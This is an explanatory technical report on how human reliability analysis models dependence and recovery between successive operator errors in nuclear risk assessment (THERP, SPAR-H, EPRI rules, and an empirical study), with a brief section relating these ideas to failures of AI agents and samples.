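# Dependence and recovery between successive operator actions, and their use for AI agents

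## What do dependence and recovery mean in a risk model?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a hazardous plant, most often a nuclear reactor, will have a serious accident. Analysts build a model that combines the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors to calculate that frequency. In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts identify the human errors that could matter, place them in the model and estimate a probability for each. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cite a 1985 NRC report that put the human contribution to risk at nuclear power plants at 50 to 70%.

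Analysts correct these probabilities for dependence and recovery. NRC (2021) defines dependence as the effect that the success or failure of one human action has on later ones. Recovery is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. Dependence usually raises the estimated risk, recovery lowers it, and either can change the result by a factor of ten or more. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) treat the two as separate steps. The analyst assigns each action a probability, adjusts it for the working conditions, assesses dependence, calculates the chances of success and failure, and only then adds recovery. Their procedure accompanies the handbook for THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), from which most later methods take their treatment of dependence.

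### From a forgotten valve to an accident frequency

In an example reactor, the steam generators need a steady supply of water to carry off heat. If the normal supply stops, two standby pumps start, and either one delivers enough. Once a month a technician shuts the outlet valve of each pump for a test and must reopen it afterwards. In a risk model, an event tree begins with the upset, here the loss of the normal supply, and branches wherever a safety function can work or fail. Each path through the tree ends in a safe plant or a damaged core. Fault trees set out how each function could fail, down to individual pumps and valves.

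The model represents the technician's lapse as a human failure event (HFE), in which the operators fail to do a required action. The probability of an HFE is called a human error probability (HEP). *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) describes an HFE as a cluster of human activities around one system or component, and notes that HRA has no standard way to set its boundary. Risk modellers usually start from the component and include every action that could disable it. Human-factors specialists start from the task and build upwards, and the two groups do not always define the same event.

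The analyst uses the trees to list the cut sets, which are the minimal combinations of failures that cause the accident. In one cut set from the example, the normal supply stops while valves A and B are both still shut. Suppose that the supply stops once in ten years and that the technician forgets each valve with a probability of 0.001. If the two lapses are independent, the probability that both happen, called the joint HEP, is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and this cut set leads to core damage once in ten million years. If a technician who forgets the first valve always forgets the second, the joint HEP is one in a thousand and core damage occurs once in ten thousand years, even though the pumps, the valves and the error rate for each valve are the same.

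The joint HEP equals the HEP of the first action times the conditional HEP of the second, which is its HEP given that the first has failed. Plain multiplication wrongly replaces the conditional HEP with the basic HEP, the value when no earlier error is involved. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) gives the limits for two errors of the same kind, each with probability *p*: the joint probability lies between *p*² and *p*. The lower limit assumes that one error never makes the other less likely. For reliable actions this range is very wide, a factor of 1,000 in the example. Samanta and Mitra also show that the example is realistic. They list repeated errors from the NRC's 1975 reactor study, including an operator who leaves all three pairs of pump discharge valves in the standby feedwater system closed after the monthly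 tests. For upsets of the kind described here, that error ranked first in importance for the probability of a core melt.

### Three ways for two actions to fail together

The simplest mechanism is that one error causes the next. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes a technician who calibrates three amplifiers in a reactor's shutdown system. If he misreads the setting for the first, he is likely to use the wrong figure for the second. Boring generalises this as "error begets error": a crew that does not realise it has made an error keeps acting on false assumptions. The influence follows the order of the work. Samanta and Mitra point out that an error on the first of three components can spread to the other two, while an error on the last can spread to neither. A broken part, however, may damage any of its neighbours, so they conclude that analysts need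 separate models for the two situations.

Two actions may also share a cause without either influencing the other. In another of the NRC's cases, a technician sets a voltmeter to the wrong scale and then uses it to calibrate a whole rack of instruments. That one mistake makes every calibration wrong. Analysts look for shared causes by checking for coupling factors, which are things two actions have in common, such as the crew, the time, the place or the cue that tells people to act.

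Finally, both actions may be hard for the same reason. At the plant that the NRC studied, two pairs of valve switches sat side by side with similar numbers and nearly identical labels, so two people could confuse them even on a normal day. An analyst who knows about such a difficulty can raise both HEPs and then multiply them, as the NRC did for the stress that follows a large loss of coolant. An analyst who has only an average HEP will underestimate how often both actions fail. For example, if half of all tasks have a 1% failure rate and the other half have a 19% failure rate, the average is 10%. Multiplying the average by itself suggests that two independent attempts at the same task both fail in 1% of cases, but they actually both fail in 1.81%. The attempts look dependent, even though neither affects the other, because a first failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones.

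In practice the mechanisms overlap, and a record of two errors in a row seldom shows which one was responsible, but they need different fixes. Correcting the misread setting promptly saves the other amplifiers. The voltmeter will keep spoiling instruments until somebody resets it, and confusing labels will mislead a new operator as well as the one who has just failed.

All of these examples show positive dependence, in which a failure makes a later failure more likely and a success makes a later success more likely. After a failure, the conditional HEP is higher than the basic HEP. Under negative dependence it is lower, as when a technician finds that he left one valve shut and checks the next one twice.

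### Recovery

Kelly and Boring teach their students that most slips don't lead to accidents, because people catch their own errors or a colleague or safety system does. The model represents this with a non-recovery probability, the chance that nobody corrects the error in time. In the feedwater example, if the crew fails to notice and reopen the forgotten valves in one case out of ten, the accident frequency is a tenth of what it would be without recovery.

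NRC works through a case with the confusing switches. After a loss of coolant, operators must open a pair of valves when a water storage tank runs low. The analysts put the chance of choosing a wrong pair at 0.01, and the chance that it would be the similar pair next door at 0.75. About two minutes later, the procedure brings the operator to that neighbouring pair, where he finds the valves already moved. The analysts gave him a 0.9 chance of realising the mistake. The resulting chance of an uncorrected error is 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.00075, which they rounded to 0.001. This calculation leaves out the other quarter of the wrong choices. If nothing corrected those, they would add 0.0025, more than three times as much as the 0.00075 above, so giving this credit for recovery means assuming that operators make the mistake for which a cue exists.

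Recovery depends heavily on how alarms and meters show the plant's state. The NRC assumed that people would rarely miss an alarm that an error set off immediately. For a slow rise in pressure shown on a wall meter, it set the probability of missing the rise as high as 0.5.

Catching an error is also a human action, and it can fail for the same reason the error occurred. For example, a second technician who reads the same misleading label adds little protection. An analyst who multiplies the error probability by an independent non-recovery probability in this case repeats the forgotten-valve mistake of treating dependent failures as independent.

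### Chains and redundant defences

Whether dependence does harm depends on how the actions combine. In a chain every step must succeed. In a redundant defence one success is enough, as with the two standby pumps, or with an error and the check that might catch it. Take two steps that each fail 10% of the time:

| | Both succeed | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 81% | 18% | 1% |
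| Full dependence, each step still failing 10% of the time overall | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| A first failure guarantees a second; a first success changes nothing | 81% | 9% | 10% |

Full dependence raises the chance that the chain works from 81% to 90%, and the chance that the defence collapses from 1% to 10%. If each step fails with probability *p* and both fail with probability *J*, then both succeed with probability 1 − 2*p* + *J*, so any increase in *J* raises the chance of complete success by the same amount. Dependence does not change the average number of failures, but it makes them occur together. The effect grows with the number of steps. Ten independent steps of this kind all succeed 35% of the time, compared with 90% for ten fully dependent steps.

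The last row of the table shows that dependence does not help every chain. There, a first error makes the second step more likely to fail, but a first success does not make it more likely to succeed. The second step now fails 19% of the time overall, the defence is as weak as under full dependence, and the chain gains nothing. A chain benefits only if success on one step also makes success on the next more likely. Boring notes that HRA rarely considers this effect and uses dependence almost entirely to increase the probability of failure. This makes sense for a PRA, since every member of a cut set has to fail before the accident happens and the analyst is nearly always looking at a defence, but it is a poor guide to a long task that one missed step can ruin.

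### What the 1975 study did

The 1975 reactor study, WASH-1400, was the first large PRA of nuclear power plants, and it already avoided treating operator errors as independent by default. It used four levels of "coupling": none, loose, tight and complete. Loose coupling applied to two test valves that an operator was supposed to open and close one after the other but might, for convenience, handle as a pair. The probability of forgetting each valve was 0.01, so the probability of forgetting both would be 0.0001 if the errors were independent and 0.01 if they were completely coupled. The study used the geometric mean of these limits, 0.001. The three amplifiers illustrated tight coupling. After an error on the first, the probability of an error on the second was 0.1, and after errors on both, an error on the third was certain.

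Samanta and Mitra object that the geometric mean is arbitrary, and the algebra supports them. When two errors have the same probability *p*, the conditional HEP of the second is the square root of *p*. An operator who forgets one valve in a hundred would, after forgetting the first valve, forget the second with a probability of 0.1. For an operator who forgets one in ten thousand, that probability would be only 0.01. The formula therefore gives weaker dependence for the more reliable operator, even though the temptation to treat the two valves as a pair is the same in both cases.

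The study also did not apply its own caution throughout. In the storage-tank analysis, each of the three people in the control room had a 0.1 chance of missing the need to act, and NRC multiplied these chances to get 0.001. It then multiplied by 0.1 for a falling meter that all three might overlook and by 0.001 for the two minutes after the alarm, which gave one in ten million. The analysts distrusted any figure below one in 100,000, but they still dropped the failure from further consideration. If the three people had always noticed or missed things together, the study's own inputs would give 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.005, where 0.5 is the chance that a single person overlooks the meter. People in one room with the same displays probably fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence, but the analysis has no measurements that show where.

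### From operators to AI agents

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, and receives the results of each. The model's context is the text it responds to, including its own earlier outputs. A sample is one answer from the model, and it can vary even when the question is the same. Several samples form a redundant defence if one right answer is enough and somebody can recognise it. The steps of an agent often form a chain, and a second model that reviews the work is an attempt at recovery. The mechanisms of joint failure may differ between these arrangements. Separate samples are not in one another's context, so an error in one cannot cause an error in another, and they can fail together only through shared causes or shared difficulty. An agent's earlier errors stay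 in its context, where they can lead to later ones. The question of transfer is whether risk models built for crews and technicians, with their levels of dependence and credit for recovery, predict how often these arrangements fail.

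## How does THERP calculate the chance of a second error?

To find the joint HEP of two actions, an analyst needs the conditional HEP of the second, but plants rarely have enough records of double errors to measure it. In THERP, the analyst calculates it instead. The analyst judges how closely the two actions are linked, picks one of five dependence levels, and puts the basic HEP of the second action into the equation for that level. Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the equations and their reasons for them in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft that the NRC issued for comment. The final edition of 1983 has the same five failure equations, and Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts still use them unchanged.

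### The equations

Let *k* be the basic HEP of the second action and *s* = 1 − *k* its basic chance of success.

| Dependence level | Chance of failure after a failure | Chance of success after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | *s* |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | (1 + 19*s*)/20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | (1 + 6*s*)/7 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | (1 + *s*)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Swain and Guttmann use 0.003 as their general HEP for forgetting a step or doing it wrongly. If two actions in a row both have this basic HEP, the equations give:

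| Dependence level | HEP of second action after a failure | HEP of second action after a success | Joint HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
| Low | 0.053 | 0.00285 | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | 0.145 | 0.0026 | 0.00044 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |

The joint HEP increases most from zero to low dependence, by a factor of almost 18. Each later step multiplies it by between two and three and a half. The analyst's most important decision is therefore whether to assume any dependence at all. Swain and Guttmann put no level between high and complete dependence because the joint HEP can only double between the two, so an extra level would hardly change it.

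When *k* is small, the conditional HEP depends almost entirely on the dependence level. At low dependence, reducing *k* from 0.003 to 0.0001 lowers the conditional HEP only from 0.053 to 0.050. Swain and Guttmann intended this, and they suggest using 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence whenever *k* is 0.01 or less. Halving the basic HEP of the second action, for example with better labels, therefore has almost no benefit in a cut set where the first action has already failed, unless the change also weakens the dependence between the two. *k* makes a visible difference only for unreliable actions. At *k* = 0.25, the same three levels give 0.29, 0.36 and 0.63.

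The success equations change the HEP much less than the failure equations do. If the second action has an HEP of 0.003, high dependence raises it to 0.50 after a failure on the first action and lowers it to 0.0015 after a success.

### One formula for all five levels

Yang and Park combine the failure equations into one. With the degree of dependence *a* as a fraction, it reads:

conditional HEP = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

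Setting *a* to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 gives the five levels. Yang and Park describe *a* as a weight that moves the result between the independent value *k* and certain failure. In a more concrete reading, the second action copies the outcome of the first with probability *a*, and otherwise fails with probability *k*, as if it were alone. After a failure, the second action's HEP is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. After a success, it can fail only when it does not copy, so its HEP is (1 − *a*)*k*. The success equations give the same result, so a single value of *a* fixes both columns of the first table. The degree of dependence, *a*, equals the HEP after a failure minus the HEP after a success.

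If the first action fails with probability *p*, the overall HEP of the second is:

*p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*k*

This is an average of the two HEPs, weighted by *a*. When *p* and *k* are equal, the second action still fails at the rate *k* overall, and dependence changes only when it fails. In that case *a* is also the correlation between the two outcomes, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0. The covariance is the joint HEP minus the product of the two overall HEPs, or *ap*(1 − *p*). Each outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives *a*. High dependence between two equally reliable actions therefore means a correlation of 0.5.

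When *p* and *k* differ, the overall HEP of the second action shifts from *k* towards *p*. Swain and Guttmann give an example of two tasks at high dependence, with basic HEPs of 0.01 and 0.001. The joint HEP is 0.005 if the less reliable task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second, a tenfold difference. In both orders the second task has an overall HEP of 0.0055, which is more than five times its basic HEP when the less reliable task comes first and about half its basic HEP when the less reliable task comes second.

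Swain and Guttmann define the basic HEP as the error probability of a task taken in isolation. The joint HEP of 0.005 can therefore exceed the second task's basic HEP of 0.001. It could not if 0.001 were the rate at which the second task fails in normal work, because two tasks cannot both fail more often than one of them does. If an analyst takes *k* from records of people doing the whole sequence, it already includes some of the dependence. This discrepancy is small in most of their work, where they find that the basic HEPs in a dependent group are usually equal or differ by less than a factor of three.

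### When dependence lowers the estimated risk

Swain and Guttmann apply the equations to a system of three valves that a technician must restore after maintenance. Water has to pass through valve 1 or valve 2, and then through valve 3. Each valve has a 0.001 chance of a mechanical fault. The technician restores them in numerical order, with high dependence between each task and the next. If the basic HEP is 0.01 for every valve, dependence raises the system's failure probability from 0.011 to 0.014. If the basic HEP for valve 3 is 0.05, dependence *lowers* the failure probability, from 0.051 to 0.038. (The fall is to 0.033 without the rounding of intermediate values in the handbook.)

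Dependence lowers the system's failure probability here because it moves the HEP for valve 3 towards the lower HEP for valve 2. The technician nearly always restores valve 2, and doing so cuts the HEP for valve 3 from 0.05 to 0.025. Valve 3 has no backup, so this reduction outweighs the greater chance of losing valves 1 and 2 together. The whole benefit comes from the success equations. If an error made the next error more likely but a success changed nothing, dependence would raise the system's failure probability to about 0.060. The draft contains no measurements showing that restoring one valve correctly halves the chance of forgetting the next, so an analyst should be wary of lowering a failure estimate on this basis.

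### Only the preceding task counts

For three or more tasks, Swain and Guttmann treat each task as depending only on the one just before it. Their example has three tasks with basic HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first and second and high dependence between the second and third. The probability that all three fail is 0.001 × 0.053 × 0.50, or about 0.00003. If the tasks were independent, the probability would be 0.000000015, which Swain and Guttmann consider unbelievably low for most human activities. They concede that the rule is "not entirely valid", but argue that the basic HEPs are too uncertain to justify a more detailed one.

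Under this rule, the influence of an error fades with each step. The degree of dependence between the first and third tasks is the product of the two links, so two links of 0.5 give 0.25. Once the technician gets a task right, any earlier error has no further effect. The rule suits errors that pass from one task to the next, but not errors that come from a shared cause or a shared difficulty. In the mixture from the previous section, half of all tasks have a 1% failure rate and the other half 19%. If somebody fails one of these tasks and then succeeds on the second attempt, the third attempt fails 17.9% of the time, because the first failure is still good evidence that the task is a hard one. A chain with the matching degree of dependence, 0.09, predicts 9.1%, because its prediction depends only on the most recent result, which was a success.

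Swain and Guttmann do not use their equations when a situation clearly does not fit them. In one example, a technician checks three instruments with test equipment that he has set up wrongly, which happens with a probability of 0.01. All three instruments then seem to need adjustment. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of these mistakes call for small adjustments and half for large ones. After a small mistake, the technician adjusts the first instrument but has a 0.9 chance of becoming suspicious at the second. After a large one, he has a 0.9 chance of becoming suspicious at the first instrument and, if he misses that, a 0.99 chance at the second. If he is still not suspicious, he adjusts the third as well. The chance that all three end up wrong is 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.0005. These inputs are also judgments. But repetition makes this technician more likely to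 notice his mistake, and no THERP level can represent that, since every level above zero makes a second error more likely than *k*. Swain and Guttmann left negative dependence out of the model because they thought it was rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant.

### What the levels stand for

The definitions of the levels are loose. Zero dependence means the result of one task does not affect the next. Swain and Guttmann think this is unusual for human actions, but they assume it for the separate steps of a written procedure once the operator has started the task and is following the text. Low dependence covers clear but weak links and interactions that the analyst has failed to foresee. High dependence means the first task very substantially affects the second. Swain and Guttmann define moderate dependence only as the level to use when neither low nor high fits.

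Complete dependence applies when an operator treats two actions as one. In some control rooms, operators reach for a pair of valve switches with both hands, so anyone who forgets one switch forgets both. The level of dependence can differ between forgetting the switches and turning them the wrong way. If both switches turn clockwise to open, an operator who turns one the wrong way will probably do the same with the other. If they open in opposite directions, complete dependence probably doesn't apply.

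Swain and Guttmann illustrate several levels of dependence with an income tax return. A customer who gives a tax firm a false but believable list of expenses creates complete dependence, because the firm can't check the list. If the customer and the firm each prepare the return separately from the same records, their errors in arithmetic and interpretation are independent. If someone checks his own sums immediately by adding each column from the top again, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom makes it low but not zero, since a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 can mislead him in either direction. If he waits a day and redoes the whole return without looking at the first version, his arithmetic is independent, but Swain and Guttmann would assign high or complete dependence to his reading of an ambiguous instruction.

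So the same two pieces of work can have zero dependence for one kind of error and complete dependence for another. An analyst who assigns a single level of dependence to the two versions of the return will be wrong about either the sums or the ambiguous instruction. The general factors that analysts weigh when choosing a level, such as closeness in time and space, have since become a separate procedure.

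### Where 5%, 15% and 50% came from

THERP's equations replaced the geometric means used in the 1975 reactor study. For two actions with the same HEP, *k*, the study's conditional HEP was the square root of *k* at the level that Swain and Guttmann call moderate. For high dependence, it was the fourth root of *k*, the geometric mean of the moderate and complete values. At *k* = 0.003, these values are 0.055 and 0.23, compared with 0.145 and 0.50 in THERP. The old moderate level was roughly as strong as THERP's low level. THERP also removes the defect that Samanta and Mitra objected to, that dependence becomes weaker as the operator becomes more reliable.

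Swain and Guttmann tried and rejected two other scales. One divided the range between *k* and 1 into equal steps on a logarithmic scale. For two equally reliable actions, its upper levels match the formulas of the 1975 study, and it adds a low level below them. With *k* = 0.003, low dependence gave a conditional HEP of 0.013 and a joint HEP of 0.00004, which they thought so small that analysts would underestimate human error. The other scale divided the range into quarters, so that low, moderate and high dependence gave about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They thought this made the jump from zero to low dependence too large. For two tasks with basic HEPs of 0.001, it raised the joint HEP from 0.000001 to 0.00025. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from *k* to 1 for low, moderate and high dependence, with 1/7 standing for 15% in the equation, because these steps gave believable answers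 for the usual range of tasks. They called them "interim values" and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

The draft records that the authors chose the values by comparing the resulting joint HEPs with their own sense of what was plausible. Yang and Park write that the values had no documented technical basis, which is correct only in the sense that no data support them. A PRA that uses the equations is therefore not evidence that joint HEPs of this size are realistic.

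### An attempt to measure the degree of dependence

More than forty years later, Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from observed errors. They used data from the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), in which Idaho National Laboratory collects errors on simple simulators to supplement scarce data from full-scale ones. The database covers 36 students and 36 professional operators, but Yang and Park analysed only the students because the professionals rarely made errors in such a simple setting. The students followed a written procedure to raise the power from 2% to 50% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a Korean training model of a reactor. Yang and Park selected 11 actions that either failed at least once or could spoil the whole run, and analysed them in pairs.

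Suppose that the first action of a pair failed in *w* trials, and that both actions failed in *m* of those. The ratio *m*/*w* then estimates the conditional HEP. Setting it equal to *a* + (1 − *a*)*k* and solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (*m*/*w* − *k*)/(1 − *k*)

Yang and Park replace negative results with zero. Of the eight pairs they print, two have estimates of 100%, three are close to 50%, and three are between 20% and 33%. At face value, these estimates put every pair above moderate dependence. Yang and Park conclude that dependence varies too widely for one fixed level to represent it.

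The counts are too small to support that conclusion. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, the first action failed in one to five of them, and both actions failed in one or two. Ratios of such small numbers would vary widely even if the true degree of dependence were the same for every pair. In the pair with the lowest estimate, the second action failed after one of the five first failures. An exact 95% confidence interval for that conditional HEP runs from 0.5% to 72%, which includes low, moderate and high dependence. In one of the pairs at 100%, the first action failed once and the second failed with it, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. All eight printed pairs also contain at least one joint failure, so they include no pair with an estimate of zero, in which the second action always succeeded after the first failed.

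The choice of *k* is a more serious problem. Yang and Park reasoned that every action in the experiment might depend on earlier ones, so no observed error rate could serve as a basic HEP. They instead used 0.001, the value listed for ordinary actions in SPAR-H, a simplified HRA method. But the students failed the first actions of the printed pairs in 6% to 33% of trials, and several of those actions also appear second in other pairs. With *k* fixed at 0.001, the formula attributes almost every overlap between errors to dependence. It would estimate *a* at about 33% for two unrelated actions that each fail a third of the time.

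Steps 4.1 and 8.4 show the size of the effect. Students failed step 4.1 in about four trials and step 8.4 in a third of all trials. If the failures were unrelated, about 1.3 of the four trials with a failure at step 4.1 would also have one at step 8.4, but two did. Yang and Park's estimate for the pair is 53%. It should be 50%, but they apparently divided a rate over 15 trials by a rate over 16. With *k* set at a third, the same counts give 25%.

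The problem was avoidable, because under THERP's equations *a* equals the HEP after a failure minus the HEP after a success, and both can be observed without assuming anything about *k*. For steps 4.1 and 8.4, the second step failed in two of four cases after a first failure and in three of eleven after a first success, so *a* is about 23%. This estimate relies on the success equations being right, and four first failures are still far too few for a reliable result, but the method does not create dependence between unrelated actions.

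One of the pairs at 100% remains after this correction. Two of the 15 students failed step 6.3.1, and the same two failed step 6.3.2. If the errors were unrelated, the same two students would fail both steps in 1 of 105 cases. One such coincidence would not be surprising among dozens of pairs, but these steps are next to each other on the same page of the procedure and in the same display window, where Swain and Guttmann would also expect strong dependence.

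The result for steps 4.1 and 8.4 fits the handbook less well, since six of the other listed actions come between them. If influence passed only from each action to the next, a degree of 0.53 across seven links would require about 0.91 on every link, but Yang and Park's estimate for one of those links is 0.50. General differences between students would explain the pattern more easily, because each trial had a different participant, and a student who finds the simulator difficult is likely to fail both early and late steps. A chain of influences between neighbouring actions cannot represent this shared difficulty. With so few errors, though, chance could also explain the mismatch.

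Yang and Park then tested which factors make dependence stronger. They recorded whether the two actions in each pair matched on each of six factors, and fitted a linear regression to the estimates of *a*. A pair that matches on all six has a predicted *a* of 94%.

| Factor on which the two actions differ | Change in *a*, percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Window of the display | −26 | 0.030 |
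| Page of the procedure | −6 | 0.527 |
| Cognitive activity, such as planning or execution | +28 | 0.042 |
| Type of task | −40 | 0.008 |
| Type of component | +9 | 0.407 |
| Type of error | −22 | 0.036 |

In three of the four significant results, dependence is weaker between dissimilar actions, as expected. The fourth, for cognitive activity, goes the other way. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action it leads to belong to one continuous task, so an error in the first carries over to the second.

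The regression inherits the bias from the fixed *k* and has other weaknesses. The six factors account for 36.5% of the variation in the estimates. The *p*-values imply about 45 pairs, but these come from only 11 actions and the same few students, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. After a standard correction for testing six factors at once, only the type of task is still significant, and only barely. The model can also predict impossible values, such as a 131% degree of dependence for two actions that differ only in cognitive activity and type of component. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and say that they are adding data and refining their estimate of *k*.

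Better data will be slow to collect for the reliable actions that matter most in a PRA. An action with a HEP of 0.003 needs almost 7,000 runs to produce 20 first failures. A second failure would follow about one of those 20 at low dependence and about three at moderate dependence, which is barely enough of a difference to tell the two levels apart.

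## How do analysts choose a dependence level?

THERP's equations turn a dependence level into a conditional HEP, but no data yet show which level fits a given pair of actions, so analysts choose the level by rule. Two sets of rules are common in the United States. Gertman and colleagues published one in 2005 in the SPAR-H manual, NUREG/CR-6883. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, built the other into its HRA Calculator software. Before applying either set, analysts must find out which HFEs occur together.

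### Finding the combinations

A large PRA model can produce more cut sets than a computer can handle, so the software discards those whose frequency falls below a limit. This step, called truncation, does little harm when failures are independent. Analysts lower the limit until a further tenfold reduction adds less than 5% to the total risk.

Truncation can delete cut sets that should be kept, because the software applies the limit before anyone has corrected the HEPs for dependence. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three HFEs whose basic HEPs are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the three are independent, their joint HEP is 10⁻⁸. With conditional HEPs of 0.5 for the second and 0.06 for the third, which correspond to high and low dependence, it is 0.0003, or 30,000 times as high. Suppose that the other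 failures in the cut set occur together once in 100,000 years. With independent HEPs, the software calculates a frequency of 10⁻¹³ per year and, at a typical limit of 10⁻¹², deletes the cut set before the analyst can correct it. The corrected frequency would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is 3,000 times the limit.

To prevent this, Grobbelaar and colleagues set the HEP of every action that follows the upset to 1 and solve the model again. Cut sets with several human errors then stay above the limit, and the software lists each distinct combination of HFEs in them. One model with 89 HFEs gave about 1.6 million cut sets and 1,292 combinations. Another, with 160 HFEs, was too large to solve this way, so they lowered the HEPs to 0.1 and raised the limit tenfold, and still found 24,331 combinations. That search was less thorough, because five HFEs at 0.1 reduce a cut set's frequency by a factor of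 100,000 and can push it below the limit.

The number of combinations is large because the same HFE can join many groups. 89 HFEs can form 3,916 pairs and more than 113,000 groups of three, and which groups matter depends on which equipment has failed. *How to incorporate human failure event recovery into minimal cut set generation* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that a cut set in a typical PRA contains between one and ten HFEs, and that the number of combinations sometimes exceeds 10,000.

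The software then puts the HFEs of each combination in the order they would occur in the accident, and the analyst assigns each one a level based only on its link with the one immediately before it, as in THERP. Finally, the analyst solves the model again with HEPs high enough to keep the cut sets, and the software replaces these HEPs with the calculated joint HEPs. In the example of Grobbelaar and colleagues, 0.067 for each of the three HFEs is high enough, because its cube is 0.0003. For a combination that nobody has analysed, Jung and colleagues keep the HEP of the first action and set the rest to 1, which amounts to complete dependence.

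### The SPAR-H table

For each pair of HFEs, a SPAR-H analyst decides whether the crew is the same, whether the actions are close in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether the crew receives additional cues before the second action. The answers lead to a level:

| Crew | Time | Location | Level with additional cues | Level without additional cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Complete | Complete |
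| Same | Close | Different | High | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | Moderate | High |
| Same | Not close | Different | Low | Moderate |
| Different | Close | Same or different | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Same or different | Low | Low |

No set of answers leads to zero dependence. Under the manual, analysts decide whether the earlier action influences the later one before they use the table, and they can reach zero only by deciding that it does not. Additional cues change the level only when the same crew performs both actions and the actions are not close in time. For example, a crew that gets a loud new alarm five minutes after its first error has the same level as a crew that gets no new cue.

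The manual adds a rule for longer sequences, under which the third error has at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high. Many analysts have applied it to any cut set with three or four HFEs. But the wording refers to "recovery in a series", such as a second, third or fourth checker, and Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, say that the rule covers only such cases. For the rule to apply, the checker has to be standing over the operator's shoulder, and their relationship has to give a reason for dependence, such as knowing and trusting each other. Whaley and Kelly could not think of a case in the NRC's plant models where the second HFE in a sequence is a check on the first. The manual also lets analysts depart from the rule if they document a compelling reason.

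Wrongly applying the rule for checkers can inflate a joint HEP more than 20-fold. Four HFEs with basic HEPs of 0.01 and low dependence between each and the next have a joint HEP of about 0.000002. An analyst who makes this mistake raises the dependence level to moderate for the third HFE and high for the fourth, and gets 0.000045.

### The EPRI decision tree

An analyst using the HRA Calculator considers more conditions. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), a review for the Nordic nuclear industry, lists them as crew, time, location, stress, whether there are enough people for both actions, whether the two actions share a cognitive element, and whether a successful action comes between them. The Calculator's decision tree leads to one of the five THERP levels. The same tree appears in NUREG-1921, a guide to HRA for fires that the NRC and EPRI wrote together.

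Two actions share a cognitive element when both follow from the same diagnosis. A crew that misreads the plant's state will then probably get both wrong. Some analysts give the shared diagnosis its own HFE in the PRA model, so that one diagnostic error makes every action that relies on the diagnosis fail. He and colleagues think this is common practice, and it has the same effect as complete dependence.

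A success between two failures gives zero dependence. The argument is that a crew that has just done something right has probably corrected its mistaken idea of the situation. The analyst must find the success in the event tree, because a cut set lists only failures. NUREG-1921 also allows zero dependence when different people perform the two actions under low stress. The rule about an intervening success has the same weakness as THERP's chain when both failures share a cause, such as poor training.

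In a comparison of six guides and methods for actions after an upset, He and colleagues found that only two conditions, crew and time, appear in all six. The HRA Calculator is the only one that includes shared cognition or intervening success, but it leaves out additional cues, one of the four conditions in SPAR-H.

### One pair of actions under both sets of rules

Whaley and Kelly work through an event at a pressurised-water reactor that was shut down for maintenance. An electrical disturbance opened a relief valve, which stuck open and drained about 2,000 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system. The operators noticed and closed off the leak within 17 minutes. The NRC then estimated how likely core damage had been. In the most important cut set, the operators fail to recognise the loss of water before it stops the cooling pumps, and then fail to inject new water in the 70 minutes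 left before core damage.

The same crew performs both actions, and both probably take place in the control room. As the level falls, the pumps start to labour and set off alarms, which give the crew additional cues. The SPAR-H dependence level therefore depends on whether 70 minutes counts as close in time. Dependence is complete if it does and moderate if it doesn't. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence instead, because they expect the alarms to make the crew reassess the situation.

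For the EPRI rules, neither route to zero is open if the crew does nothing right between the two failures. Both actions rely on recognising the same loss of water, which counts in favour of dependence. Suppose, however, that the crew correctly completes another required action in between. The EPRI level is then zero, while the SPAR-H table gives the same result as before, since successes are not among its four conditions. With an illustrative basic HEP of 0.01 for each action, the results are:

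| Rule | Level | Conditional HEP | Joint HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H table, 70 minutes close in time | Complete | 1 | 0.01 |
| SPAR-H table, 70 minutes not close in time | Moderate | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Whaley and Kelly's judgment | Zero | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| EPRI rule, with a success in between | Zero | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

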